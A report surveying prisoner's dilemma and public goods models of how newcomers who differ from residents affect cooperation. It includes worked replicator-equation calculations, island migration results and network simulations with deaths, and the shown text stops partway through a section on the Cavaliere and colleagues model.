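# Newcomers and Cooperation: Prisoner's Dilemma Models in Which Arrivals Differ from Residents

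## The game, the community and the ways newcomers can differ

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours spread in a population whose members tend to copy whatever behaviour is most successful. Some of its models describe communities that take in outsiders. Members face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by not helping but everyone is worse off if nobody helps. Newcomers differ from residents: they may help more readily, work more productively or learn from different people. Researchers use equations and simulations to work out whether cooperation then grows or shrinks, and which assumptions determine the result.

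Suppose forty villagers draw water from one irrigation channel. Each spring, twenty of them clear it, and the other twenty use the water without helping. Then ten strangers settle in the village. If all ten help, some of the idle villagers may follow their example, but the water also runs better for people who do nothing, so a few of the diggers may stop. If none of the ten help, the diggers may give up, or they may carry on because they rarely deal with the strangers. The outcome depends on what each choice earns, whose example people follow and who deals with whom, so a model has to specify all three.

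In this report, a newcomer is someone who enters the community from outside, and a resident is someone who was born in it or already belonged to it when the newcomer arrived. Many of the papers call them "immigrants" and "natives". A cooperator gives up some of their own payoff to benefit others, while a defector takes such benefits and gives up nothing.

### The two games

In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two burglars in separate cells and make each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves three years. If both stay silent, each serves one year on a minor charge, and if both confess, each serves two. Staying silent counts as cooperating because it helps the other burglar. As Szabó and Fáth recount in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, the mathematician Albert Tucker made up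 the story in 1950 to illustrate a kind of game two scientists at the RAND Corporation had been studying.

Modellers usually replace the years in prison with points. The table gives one player's points, with the values most common in the literature.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Player defects | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

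The order T > R > P > S makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Yet two players who both defect get only 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. For repeated play, theorists usually also require that 2R exceed T + S, so that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

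Many simulations vary only one of the four payoffs. Jeong and Yu (2018), in *Prisoner's dilemma game on complex networks with a death process*, set R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = b, where b lies between 1 and 2 and measures how tempting it is to defect. Against a defector, both choices then earn nothing, so defecting is no longer strictly better. Perc and Szolnoki (2009), in *Coevolutionary games*, note that this version is therefore known as the "weak" prisoner's dilemma. They also give a stricter form, in which a cooperator gives up c so that the partner gains b, making T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Using the weak version seems to matter little on grids, where earlier work found the same qualitative behaviour with S slightly below P.

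The village channel involves more than two people at a time, and for such cases modellers use the public goods game. Suppose five villagers share one stretch of the channel and each can put in a day's work. Every day of work produces water worth r days, and the water runs equally to all five fields, including the fields of those who stayed at home. The number r is the multiplication factor. With r = 3, a villager's net gain depends on how many of the other four contribute:

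| Others who contribute | Villager contributes | Villager stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

Staying at home is better by 0.4 in every row because a contributor gets back only r/n of the day's work, where n is the size of the group. Here r/n is 3/5, or 0.6. When r is greater than 1 but smaller than n, everybody gains if everybody contributes, but each person still does better by staying at home. With two players and an all-or-nothing choice, this is the prisoner's dilemma again.

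The dependence on n matters for models with arrivals because many of them leave empty places on the grid for newcomers to fill, and groups next to an empty place are smaller. In a group of two with r = 3, a contributor gets back 1.5 for each unit put in, so the dilemma disappears. A newcomer who fills an empty place therefore slightly changes the neighbours' incentives, whatever the newcomer does.

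### Imitation in place of reasoning

Classical game theory assumes that players reason perfectly and know that the others do too. For a single prisoner's dilemma, it predicts that both players defect, because only then can neither gain by changing their choice alone. Evolutionary models drop the assumption of perfect reasoning. Each individual plays a strategy, adds up the points, looks at another individual and may copy their strategy. Szabó and Fáth justify this approach by the limits of human reasoning and the effort needed to find out what every option would yield. In biology, copying represents reproduction, because a strategy that scores more points leaves more offspring.

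The imitation rule states how likely the copying is. Under the simplest rule an individual always adopts the strategy of the best-scoring neighbour. Jeong and Yu use a gentler one, in which the chance grows with the difference in payoff:

chance of copying = (other's payoff − own payoff) / (b × k)

where k is the number of links of whichever of the two has more. If b = 1.2 and both people have twelve links, someone with 6 points copies a neighbour with 9 points with a chance of 3/14.4, about 21%. Nobody copies a neighbour who earns less. The Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics, allows for such mistakes. There the chance is 1/(1 + exp(−d/K)), where d is the other's lead in points and K is the amount of noise. With K = 0.5, a lead of one point gives a chance of 88%, and an individual who is one point ahead still copies the poorer neighbour 12% of the time.

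*Cooperation, Punishment and Immigration* (Pin and Rogers, 2015) models newcomers without relying on imitation. Each person compares expected lifetime payoffs on entering the society, then cooperates or defects for life. Different incentives alone can therefore lead newcomers to behave differently from residents.

Imitation on its own does nothing for cooperation. Suppose that every villager is equally likely to meet every other, and let ρ be the share who cooperate. Per game, a cooperator earns on average Rρ + S(1 − ρ) and a defector earns Tρ + P(1 − ρ). The defector's lead is

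(T − R)ρ + (P − S)(1 − ρ),

which is positive for every ρ, since T exceeds R and P exceeds S. With the standard values the lead is 1 + ρ. When half the village cooperates, cooperators average 1.5 points and defectors 3; when nine in ten cooperate, the averages are 2.7 and 4.6. People copy the higher earners, ρ falls, and it goes on falling towards zero. By then everyone earns 1 point per game, although a village of cooperators would have earned 3.

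The same equation has a second equilibrium at ρ = 1, because a village of cooperators has no defector to copy. This equilibrium lasts until the first defector moves in. Conversely, a single group of cooperators who settle among defectors raises ρ only temporarily. Both conclusions assume that each person either always cooperates or always defects. They can change if people use strategies that respond to a partner's last move, such as tit-for-tat, or if neighbourhoods are fixed.

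### How clusters can save cooperators

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put the players on a grid, where each plays only with those nearby, and found that cooperators could survive indefinitely. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out the conditions for the case of four neighbours. Each player receives the average payoff from the four games and then copies the best earner among the neighbours, or keeps the old strategy if nobody nearby did better. One of their examples has R = 3, S = 0, T = 3.5 and P = 0.5:

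| Cooperating neighbours | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A defector still earns more than a cooperator with the same number of cooperating neighbours, but cooperators in a cluster can have more cooperating neighbours than the defectors around them. Consider a three-by-three block of cooperators surrounded by defectors. The cooperator in the centre has four cooperating neighbours and earns 3, those in the middle of each side earn 2.25, and those at the corners earn 1.5. A defector just outside the block touches only one cooperator and earns 1.25, less than that cooperator does. So all twelve defectors along the edge switch to cooperating, and the block grows from nine to twenty-one in one round. Schweitzer and colleagues started a simulation this way on a grid of 1,600 players,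 about half of one percent of them cooperators, and the cooperators became the majority.

If the same nine cooperators are scattered singly, they disappear after one round, because each earns 0 while all its neighbours earn 1.25. In a model of arrivals, this means that where newcomers settle can matter as much as how they behave.

The grid also limits the damage from a defector. One defector in a field of cooperators earns 3.5, and its four neighbours copy it. Each of these four now earns 2.75, but the cooperators around them can see others farther from the defectors who earn 3, so they keep cooperating. The defection stops at five people, whereas in the fully mixed village one defector was enough to make everyone defect.

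This protection holds only for some payoffs. The standard values 5, 3, 1 and 0 lie exactly on the border between a region in which cooperators survive in small clusters and one in which defectors take over whatever the random starting arrangement. If (T + 3P)/4 exceeds R, a defector with one cooperating neighbour earns more than a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours, and no cluster survives.

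### Five differences

The ten strangers may differ from the villagers in strategy, with a larger or smaller share of cooperators among them. Jeong and Yu vary this share. The strangers may also differ in productivity. *Moderate immigration may promote a peak of cooperation among natives* (2020) concerns "efficient cooperators", whose contributions to the common pool count for more than a resident's.

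Newcomers can differ in how readily they learn and whom they copy, as well as in how they behave on arrival. A newcomer who defects at first may later cooperate, or may never pay attention to what others do. In *Acculturation and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Lütz, Amaral and Wardil (2021) describe learning with two probabilities: p, that a newcomer imitates residents, and q, that a newcomer imitates other newcomers. They study the four extreme combinations and name them using terms from the psychology of migration.

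| | Copies other newcomers (q = 1) | Does not copy them (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies residents (p = 1) | Integration | Assimilation |
| Does not copy residents (p = 0) | Separation | Marginalization |

Under marginalization, a newcomer never learns from anyone. Residents can copy anybody in all four cases, so newcomers can always influence residents, while the reverse is true only in some cases.

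Newcomers can also differ in their connections. Jeong and Yu compare newcomers who link to network members at random with newcomers who direct one of their links towards well-connected members. In Pin and Rogers's model, a person born in the country inherits a parent's relationships, while an immigrant starts with none and has to search for partners. The immigrant has this disadvantage even if the two are otherwise alike.

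Models often combine several of these differences. In the model of Lütz and colleagues, half the newcomers are defectors and half are efficient cooperators, so their arrival changes both the mix of strategies and the average productivity. We can therefore learn little from it about newcomers who are merely more cooperative. Models can also vary in how residents treat newcomers, which is a property of the community. In Pin and Rogers's model, for instance, a government expels newcomers who defect.

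### Arrival and movement

The word "migration" in this literature covers two processes. Szabó and Fáth use it for players who keep their strategy but get new neighbours, either by moving to an empty site or by swapping places with another player. If two villagers exchange houses, there are still twenty diggers among forty people, so any effect on cooperation has to come afterwards, from the new neighbourhoods. Much of the work on movement concerns the rules for when individuals move.

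Ten arrivals change the makeup of the village before anyone copies another player's strategy. They may bring in a strategy or a level of skill that nobody there had. They also need room, which in the model of Lütz and colleagues comes from random deaths that leave empty sites. Newcomers fill a fraction of these sites at each step. Jeong and Yu add newcomers to the network in batches, with a pause between batches, while Pin and Rogers have a constant inflow alongside births. Arrival rates are therefore hard to compare across papers, because a "high" rate may be high relative to the vacancies in one paper and relative to the whole community in another.

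The modeller's choice of boundary partly determines which of the two processes a model contains. If the strangers come from the next valley and the model includes both valleys, they have moved within the population rather than joined it from outside.

### Three meanings of "cooperation rose"

A reported rise in cooperation may mean that cooperators make up a larger share of everyone present, that more residents cooperate, or that the society supports more people. Jeong and Yu use the third measure. In their model, individuals who earn too little may die, and χ is the change in population divided by the number of newcomers. If ten people arrive and the population ends up ten larger than before they came, χ is 1; if it ends up ten smaller, χ is −1. They count an immigration as successful when χ is above zero.

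These measures can disagree. The village starts with twenty cooperators among forty people, or 50%.

| What happens | Cooperators among all | Cooperators among residents | χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cooperators arrive and nobody changes | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 1 |
| Ten cooperators arrive and four resident cooperators stop | 26 of 50 (52%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 1 |
| Ten defectors arrive and two resident defectors start to cooperate | 22 of 50 (44%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 1 |
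| Ten cooperators arrive and twelve resident defectors die | 30 of 38 (79%) | 20 of 28 (71%) | −0.2 |

In the top row, cooperation rises by ten percentage points entirely because the newcomers are added to the count, as no villager has changed their behavior. Lütz and colleagues call this kind of growth trivial, so they measure cooperation among residents. The overall share is even more misleading in the second row, where it rises although the newcomers' arrival has made residents less cooperative. In the bottom row, both shares rise steeply because defectors have died.

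Resident cooperation is the most informative of the three for judging whether newcomers influence the people already there, but it has two weaknesses. Lütz and colleagues count everyone born in the population as a resident, and children inherit their parents' strategy, except that the children of efficient cooperators become ordinary cooperators. Some "resident" cooperators are therefore newcomers' children who never changed strategy. Lütz and colleagues also plot the density of resident cooperators, which can fall because newcomers have taken up space, even if the remaining residents cooperate as much as before.

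The gap between overall cooperation and cooperation among residents also appears in models built for quite different purposes. In Pin and Rogers's model, when the government expels defecting newcomers more often, newcomers defect less and overall cooperation rises. However, more citizens defect, because defectors have more cooperators to exploit.

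## Calculations for fully mixed populations

When members of a fully mixed community play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, imitation alone drives x, the share who cooperate, to zero. A short calculation shows how much arrivals can raise x.

### The replicator equation with arrivals

Suppose that people copy a random other member with a chance proportional to that member's lead in payoff. The share x can change only when a cooperator and a defector meet, and the frequency of such meetings is proportional to x(1 − x). This gives the replicator equation,

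x′ = x(1 − x) × (cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff),

where x′ is the rate at which x changes. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), a review, notes that the same equation holds for genes when individuals reproduce at a rate proportional to their fitness. It applies to very large populations, in which chance plays no part.

In the strict version of the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating costs c, cooperators and defectors receive help equally often, so the payoff difference is always −c and the equation simplifies to x′ = −c x(1 − x). *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020) solves this equation for a population that starts with 95% cooperators, and the defectors still take over. If c is 0.1, the share of cooperators falls from 95% to 5% in about 59 units of time.

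Now let newcomers take over a fraction m of the places in each unit of time, while the same number of members leave at random. A share p of the newcomers cooperate. Those who leave take cooperators with them in the proportion x, and those who arrive bring them in the proportion p, so arrivals add m(p − x):

x′ = −c x(1 − x) + m(p − x)

The extra term is the same if nobody leaves and the community simply grows by a fraction m per unit of time.

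The figures in this example and the repeated-games example below are illustrative calculations made for this report, not published results. Suppose c = 0.1, m = 0.05 and p = 0.5, so that half the newcomers cooperate. Setting x′ to zero gives x² − 1.5x + 0.25 = 0, and cooperation settles at 19%. In a community of 1,000, fifty people arrive per unit of time, and twenty-five of them cooperate. Meanwhile, about ten cooperators leave and about fifteen switch to defecting. Imitation continues to reduce cooperation, so the share stays at 19% only because new cooperators keep arriving. If arrivals stop, it drops below 1% within about 32 units of time.

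| Arrival rate m | Cooperators settle at, if half the newcomers cooperate | If all newcomers cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 29% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 38% | 100% |

The share of cooperators never rises above p, however fast people arrive. When all newcomers cooperate, it settles at m/c, and it reaches 100% once m is as large as c. Even then, there is no net switching from defection to cooperation, and the share is high only because newcomers arrive faster than the community can turn them into defectors.

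Population geneticists have long used an equation of this form. In the continent-island model, described in *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (2013), an island receives a constant stream of migrants from a continent. If the migrants all carry a gene variant that does badly on the island, and neither variant is dominant, the island's own, better variant disappears once the migration rate reaches the strength of selection in its favour. Likewise, defection disappears here once m reaches c. The survey also shows that arrivals enter the equation in the same way as mutation, with newcomers replacing offspring that have changed type at random.

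Results about mutation therefore also apply to arrivals. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of the delayed replicator-mutator equation* (2021), mutation allows cooperators and defectors to coexist in the prisoner's dilemma, and the paper treats such a stable mixture as an emergence of cooperation. That seems too generous a description for a community with arrivals, since the mixture lasts only as long as newcomers keep arriving.

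### Tipping points in the repeated game

Arrivals can have a lasting effect when people meet repeatedly and respond to what their partner did. Tit for tat is the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, four rounds yield these totals:

| | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays tit for tat | 12 | 3 |
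| Player always defects | 8 | 4 |

Let x now be the share who play tit for tat. They earn 12x + 3(1 − x) on average and constant defectors earn 8x + 4(1 − x), so the lead of tit for tat is 5x − 1. It is negative below x = 0.2 and positive above. This threshold frequency, x\*, splits the possible starts in two: a community with 19% tit-for-tat players ends up with none, and one with 21% ends up with nothing else. The slope, k = 5, measures how fast the lead grows with x. With arrivals, the equation becomes

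x′ = k x(1 − x)(x − x\*) + m(p − x).

Suppose the community cooperates and all the newcomers are defectors, so p = 0. Dividing by x shows that cooperation grows only where k(1 − x)(x − x\*) is larger than m. That expression is zero at x\* and at 1 and peaks halfway between them, at x = 0.6, where it equals k(1 − x\*)²/4. If m is larger than this peak, x falls at every level, so the critical value of m/k is (1 − x\*)²/4 = 0.16.

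| m/k (all newcomers defect) | Cooperators settle at | Threshold moves to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.07 | 90% | 30% |
| 0.12 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.15 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.16 | 60% | 60% |
| Above 0.16 | 0% | none |

As arrivals increase, cooperation declines from 100% to 60%, then collapses to zero with little warning when the rate rises slightly further. Reducing arrivals afterwards doesn't restore it, because a community without cooperators is also stable.

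In the opposite case, everybody starts by defecting and all the newcomers play tit for tat, so p = 1. Dividing the equation by 1 − x shows that cooperation grows when m is larger than k x(x\* − x). That expression is largest at x = 0.1, halfway to the threshold, where it equals k x\*²/4. Cooperation therefore takes over if m/k exceeds x\*²/4 = 0.01. Below that rate, it levels off under 10% and is sustained only by the arrival of newcomers, as in the one-shot game.

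The outcome depends only on m/k, the ratio of the arrival rate to the speed of imitation, because imitation counteracts the effect of arrivals. If people imitate slowly, with k at 0.05 per week, a cooperative community of 10,000 collapses when more than 80 defectors arrive each week. A defecting community of the same size becomes cooperative when slightly more than 5 tit-for-tat players arrive each week.

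The critical rate is sixteen times higher for newcomers who defect than for newcomers who play tit for tat because it grows with the square of the distance they have to move the community. Defectors have to lower the share of tit for tat from 100% to 20%, a range in which imitation favours tit for tat, while newcomers who play tit for tat only have to raise it from zero to 20%. The first distance is four times the second. The asymmetry thus comes entirely from the low threshold. If the payoff for mutual defection is 1.75 instead of 1, the threshold is exactly 50% and both critical rates are 0.0625. When the threshold is above 50%, cooperation is easier to destroy than to start.

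The threshold also depends on the number of rounds. With the standard payoffs and n rounds, tit for tat's lead is (2n − 3)x − 1.

| Rounds | Threshold x\* | m/k at which defectors destroy cooperation | m/k at which cooperators start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 0.11 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 6% | 0.22 | 0.0009 |

With only two rounds, the threshold is 100%, so tit for tat can't spread. How long people expect to deal with each other may therefore matter more than how many newcomers arrive.

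Real groups of newcomers would be mixed. If half of them play tit for tat and half defect, a defecting community still turns cooperative once m/k exceeds about 0.023, and ends up about 99% cooperative. The defectors among the newcomers do little extra harm because the community was already full of defectors. But if tit-for-tat players make up less than the threshold of 20% of newcomers, no arrival rate can start cooperation.

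The formula x\*²/4 has been published for mosquitoes. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that stops mosquitoes from spreading dengue, spreads through a mosquito population if its frequency is above a threshold and dies out if it is below. *Deploying dengue-suppressing Wolbachia* (Turelli and Barton, 2017) gives the square of this threshold divided by four as the rate of infected immigration needed to convert an uninfected population. It also includes field data from Pyramid Estate, a neighbourhood near Cairns in Australia that received too few infected immigrants to convert. Pyramid Estate lies across a highway from an area where researchers released infected mosquitoes in 2011. For more than two years after the releases ended, about 10.6% of the mosquitoes there carried the bacterium, and the share neither rose sharply nor fell to zero. According to the formula, a population stuck like this stays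 below half its threshold, so Turelli and Barton put the threshold at 21% or more.

They also found that one brief, large release is more efficient than a gradual one, because selection removes infected mosquitoes while their share is below the threshold. The same holds in the example with tit for tat. Replacing slightly more than 20 of every 100 members at once is enough to pass the threshold. If newcomers arrive steadily, it takes about 35 per 100 members at twice the critical rate and about 98 at 1.1 times the critical rate.

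### Islands that exchange people

The calculations so far assume that newcomers keep arriving in the same mix, whatever happens in the places they come from. Schweitzer and Behera (2012), in *Optimal migration promotes the outbreak of cooperation in heterogeneous populations*, drop this assumption by dividing a population among several fully mixed islands of equal size. In every generation, each person plays four rounds with everyone else on their island, for the standard payoffs. A strategy's share on the island then grows or shrinks in proportion to its payoff relative to the island's average. Finally, a fraction m of each island's people leave and spread evenly over the other islands. These migrants are a cross-section of the island they leave, so newcomers differ from residents only to the extent that the islands differ.

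The islanders use four strategies: tit for tat, constant defection, constant cooperation, and "anti-tit-for-tat", which starts with defection and then does the opposite of the partner's last move. On an isolated island, a population of constant defectors is stable, and so is a population of tit-for-tat players, with or without constant cooperators. Anti-tit-for-tat doesn't last. Against constant defectors alone, tit for tat needs the 20% share derived above to take over. Schweitzer and Behera call this takeover the "outbreak of cooperation". With all four strategies present, slightly more of the possible starting mixes lead to defection than to cooperation.

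People who always cooperate make an outbreak of cooperation harder. A constant defector earns 5 points from them in every round, but gets 5 from a tit-for-tat player only once. Schweitzer and Behera fitted a line to the border between the two outcomes, and a population of 31% tit-for-tat players, 57% constant cooperators and 12% defectors lies on it. So cooperation may fail even when 88% are willing to cooperate at first. Newcomers who help everybody unconditionally could therefore tip a community towards defection, even though their arrival at first raises the share of cooperators.

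To study migration, Schweitzer and Behera mostly return to two strategies, tit for tat and constant defection. In one example, five islands start with 30%, 25%, 18%, 15% and 10% tit-for-tat players. Without migration, the two islands above the threshold become cooperative and the other three don't. If 8% of each island's people move in every generation, all five become cooperative, but if 20% move, all five end up defecting. This is partly because the starting average is 19.6%, just under the threshold, so defection would win if the islands merged into one. A little migration lets cooperation grow on the two better islands before they share their cooperators, whereas a lot of migration evens out the islands too early.

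A harder test has six islands, five of them with nobody but defectors. Tit for tat exists only on the remaining one.

| Tit-for-tat players on that island at the start | Migration rates that make all six islands cooperative |
|---|---|
| 31% | none |
| 32% | 0.07 |
| 40% | 0.07 to 0.095 |
| 100% | 0.07 to 0.155 |

Below 7%, too few cooperators reach the other islands to lift any of them over the threshold. Above the upper limit, the cooperative island loses cooperators and takes in defectors so quickly that its own share of cooperators falls below the threshold, and it has none left to send. These limits correspond to the two critical rates in the worked example, but they are much closer together because each of the five defecting islands receives only a fifth of the emigrants, while all the cooperative island's newcomers come from places where most people defect. Adding islands narrows the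 band further, and with eight islands a single cooperative one can no longer convert the rest.

Within these limits, dividing the population into islands helps cooperators. A 32% share of one island out of six is only about 5% of the whole population, a quarter of what tit for tat would need if everybody mixed. Cooperators who land on a new island multiply there before the next round of migration.

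The upper limit on the migration rate depends on the exchange being two-way. If people left the cooperative island and nobody replaced them, the mix of strategies among those who stayed would not change, and a high rate would not harm cooperation there. Schweitzer and Behera defend two-way movement as realistic over many generations, because emigrants or their children often return to start businesses. The benefit of migration also depends on repeated play. Schweitzer and Behera contrast their result with earlier models of competing groups, where members play the one-shot game and migration helps defectors invade. The equations above would lead us to expect this difference, because the one-shot game has no threshold for arriving cooperators to cross.

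### A steady supply in a population that can die out

The replicator equation follows shares and takes the community's survival for granted. McAvoy, Fraiman and colleagues (2017), in *Public Goods Games in Populations with Fluctuating Size*, let the number of individuals vary. Everyone plays in a single public goods game, to which a cooperator contributes a fraction w of its expected offspring. With r as the multiplication factor and x as the cooperators' share, the average numbers of offspring are

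cooperator: f(1 − w + w r x)
defector: f(1 + w r x)

where f is the number that an individual would have without the game. It falls as the population becomes crowded. In the most interesting case f is always slightly below 1, so defectors on their own die out while cooperators on their own can grow.

Whether a small population survives then depends on chance. McAvoy and colleagues started simulations with five cooperators and five defectors, with w = 0.1 and r = 2. In about 85% of the runs, the whole population soon died out. In the other 15%, the defectors died out first, and the cooperators filled the available space and were still there after a billion generations.

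In larger populations defectors rarely disappear by chance, so survival depends on a steady supply of new cooperators. In this model they come from mutation, which gives one offspring in a hundred a random strategy, cooperation or defection with equal chances. The population starts with 2,500 of each type, and f is at most 0.999. It dies out with w = 0 or w = 0.002, but with w = 0.01 it persists at about 1,500 cooperators and 3,500 defectors. Because f is at most 0.999, the population persists only if the game adds at least 0.001 offspring per head. On average the game adds w(r − 1)x. At w = 0.002 this is 0.0009, slightly too little, even though 45% would cooperate. At w = 0.01 only 29% cooperate, but each contributes five times as much, and the average gain is 0.003.

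The 29% is a check on the simple equation for the one-shot game. With a cost c of 0.01, a mutation rate m of 0.01 and p = 0.5, the equation gives 29.3%, compared with 29.5% in the full model.

A higher w can also raise the number of cooperators while lowering their share. McAvoy and colleagues show this in a setting where defectors can survive by themselves:

| w | Cooperators | Defectors | Cooperators' share |
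|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 50% |
| 0.002 | 4,287 | 5,219 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 5,806 | 13,890 | 29% |

Arrivals could presumably take the place of mutation here, since both have the same effect on the cooperators' share. Unlike a mutation, which changes the type of an individual who would have been born anyway, a newcomer adds an individual to the population, so even a stream of defectors would delay extinction. McAvoy and colleagues mention a related model by Behar and colleagues in which local populations boom and collapse, but the population as a whole survives because migration brings back those who produce the common resource.

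### What full mixing leaves out

All these calculations treat a newcomer as an ordinary member from the moment of arrival. The newcomer meets everybody and can copy or be copied by anybody. The equations can't represent people who learn only from other newcomers, or newcomers who arrive without connections. They also leave out neighbourhoods, so cooperators can't gain from forming clusters.

Assuming full mixing loses little for some purposes. *Moderate immigration may promote a peak of cooperation among natives* includes fully mixed equations for births, deaths and arrivals, which predict population size on a grid very well over part of the parameter range. But the paper's explanation for cooperation among residents depends on location, with clusters of cooperating residents forming around a few efficient cooperators.

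## Simulations of arrivals into a cooperative network

In a network, each person deals only with certain contacts, so the effect of newcomers also depends on whom they link to. Several researchers have simulated newcomers joining networks where almost everyone already cooperates, to see how many defectors these networks can absorb and what makes them more vulnerable.

### How deaths produce a society of cooperators

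Jeong and Yu begin with a random network in which people have 12 contacts on average and choose at random whether to cooperate or defect. In each time step, everyone first plays the weak prisoner's dilemma with all their contacts. A cooperating contact gives a cooperator 1 point and a defector 1.2 (b = 1.2). Everyone then looks at one random contact and may copy that person's strategy if that person earned more. Finally, anyone who earned less than a minimum payoff has a 10% chance of dying. Nobody is born, and survivors do not replace the contacts they lose.

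In the simulations with newcomers, the minimum is 2.5 points. Cooperators and defectors both need three cooperating contacts to be safe, because even a defector would earn only 2.4 points from two. The rule gives cooperators no direct advantage. At the start, people have about six cooperating contacts each, and most people are safe. But defectors earn more, so their contacts copy them, and soon many defectors have only defectors around them. These defectors earn nothing and die. Cooperators who deal mainly with one another survive, and in most runs they end up as the only people left.

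On average, 4,848 of 20,000 people survived, 7,366 of 30,000, and 9,685 of 40,000, or about a quarter each time. In an all-cooperator network, every survivor must have at least three contacts, since anyone with fewer would eventually have died. Survivors with exactly three would eventually die if they lost one.

### Deaths per newcomer

Jeong and Yu then add newcomers in waves to reflect sudden inflows after wars or economic crises. Each newcomer gets roughly the society's average number of links, all to randomly chosen members, and faces the same minimum payoff as everyone else.

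Because nobody is born in the model, χ, their measure of population change per newcomer, comes down to

χ = 1 − deaths / newcomers.

It is negative when more people die than arrive, whether the dead are residents or newcomers.

χ measures population, so a low value doesn't mean that cooperation has fallen. After a disturbance, the society usually returns to a state in which almost everyone cooperates. An inflow can therefore leave the share of cooperators unchanged whether it kills hundreds of people or nobody.

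These deaths follow from the rules of the game. A defecting newcomer does no harm on arrival, because in the weak prisoner's dilemma a cooperator loses no points by being linked to a defector. But a newcomer who exploits ten cooperators earns 12 points, while a resident with ten cooperating contacts earns 10 and may copy the newcomer. If the resident does, each of the resident's cooperating contacts loses a point. Someone who had only three cooperating contacts drops from 3 points to 2 and, unless their score rises, lives for another ten steps on average. When they die, other people lose a contact.

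In the first set of simulations, 80% of the newcomers cooperated, and each wave was 1% of the number of residents. χ depended on the total number of newcomers relative to the residents, but hardly at all on the size of the society. A society twice as large can therefore take in about twice as many newcomers before χ turns negative.

The other simulations use a society of 7,582 residents and waves of 50 newcomers. χ was positive when the newcomers were few and mostly cooperators, and it stayed positive even for large numbers of newcomers when almost all of them cooperated. When 450 newcomers arrived in nine waves and 80%, 85% or 90% of them cooperated, longer pauses between waves raised χ until the pause was long enough for the society to settle before the next wave. When only 70% cooperated, the length of the pause made no difference, and Jeong and Yu don't explain why.

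### When only cooperators arrive

If all newcomers cooperate, nobody has a defector to copy, nobody dies and χ is always 1. Jeong and Yu tested whether such newcomers could still make the society more vulnerable to later defectors. They added different numbers of cooperating newcomers, then ten defectors, and then ten more defectors 1,000 steps later. They call the society stable if χ for these 20 defectors is positive. It was positive when few cooperators had arrived, but became negative once there were more than roughly 570 of them, or about 7.5% of the number of original residents.

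"Unstable" is a strong word for this result. χ is negative when more than 20 people die in a society that has grown to about 8,150, so a society that loses 21 people, about a quarter of one percent of its members, counts as unstable even if cooperation recovers completely.

A second comparison rules out size alone as the explanation for the difference. Jeong and Yu added 200 newcomers to each of two cooperative societies of 7,582 people, one made up entirely of residents and the other of 7,388 residents and 194 earlier newcomers. Unless all 200 cooperated, χ was lower in the mixed society, and the gap widened as the share of earlier newcomers increased.

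Jeong and Yu attribute the difference to the structure of the network, but they don't identify the feature responsible. It may be the number of links. Each newcomer arrives with an average number of links, and each link also gives a resident an extra contact. If the number of newcomers is a fraction m of the number of residents, the average number of contacts is multiplied by (1 + 2m)/(1 + m), an increase of about 7% at m = 0.075. A defector then has more cooperators to exploit, although cooperators also have more contacts to spare. Another possible cause is that random links join parts of the network that previously had few links between them, which gives defection new routes to spread.

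### One link to a well-connected resident

Jeong and Yu also tried a small change in how newcomers link. Each newcomer made one link to a member chosen with a probability proportional to that member's number of contacts, and the rest at random. When 80% of the newcomers were cooperators, the society could take in substantially more people before χ fell to zero. They attribute this to newcomers being able to learn a suitable strategy from the well-connected member.

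The imitation rule makes this plausible. The defecting newcomer in the earlier example earns 12 points from ten cooperators. An ordinary resident with ten cooperating contacts earns 10, so the newcomer never copies that resident. A resident with 20 cooperating contacts earns 20. If the newcomer compares itself with this resident, the chance of copying is (20 − 12)/(1.2 × 21), or 32%, where the 21 includes the link to the newcomer. With purely random links, a newcomer is less likely to be connected to anyone who earns more than it does.

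This benefit depends on newcomers being able to change their strategy after they arrive. Jeong and Yu report it only for mixed groups of newcomers, so it is unknown whether the benefit would also raise the 7.5% limit for cooperating newcomers.

### Newcomers who copy a member's contacts

Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues (2011), in *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks*, simulated newcomers joining a network, usually of 100 members. At every step one newcomer joins and one randomly chosen member leaves, regardless of payoff. The newcomer picks a successful member as a role model, copies that member's strategy, and links to the role model with probability p and to each of the role model's contacts with probability q. About one newcomer in 10,000 adopts the opposite strategy instead. Nobody changes strategy after joining.

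A cooperator loses c for each contact, and each contact gains b. The chance of becoming a role model is proportional to (1 + δ)^payoff, where δ measures how strongly success attracts newcomers. A defector with k cooperating contacts has a payoff of kb, while a cooperator with the same contacts has k(b − c). The difference is kc, so newcomers are (1 + δ)^(kc) times as likely to choose the defector. With c = 1 and δ = 0.01, this factor is 1.05 for five contacts and 1.64 for fifty.

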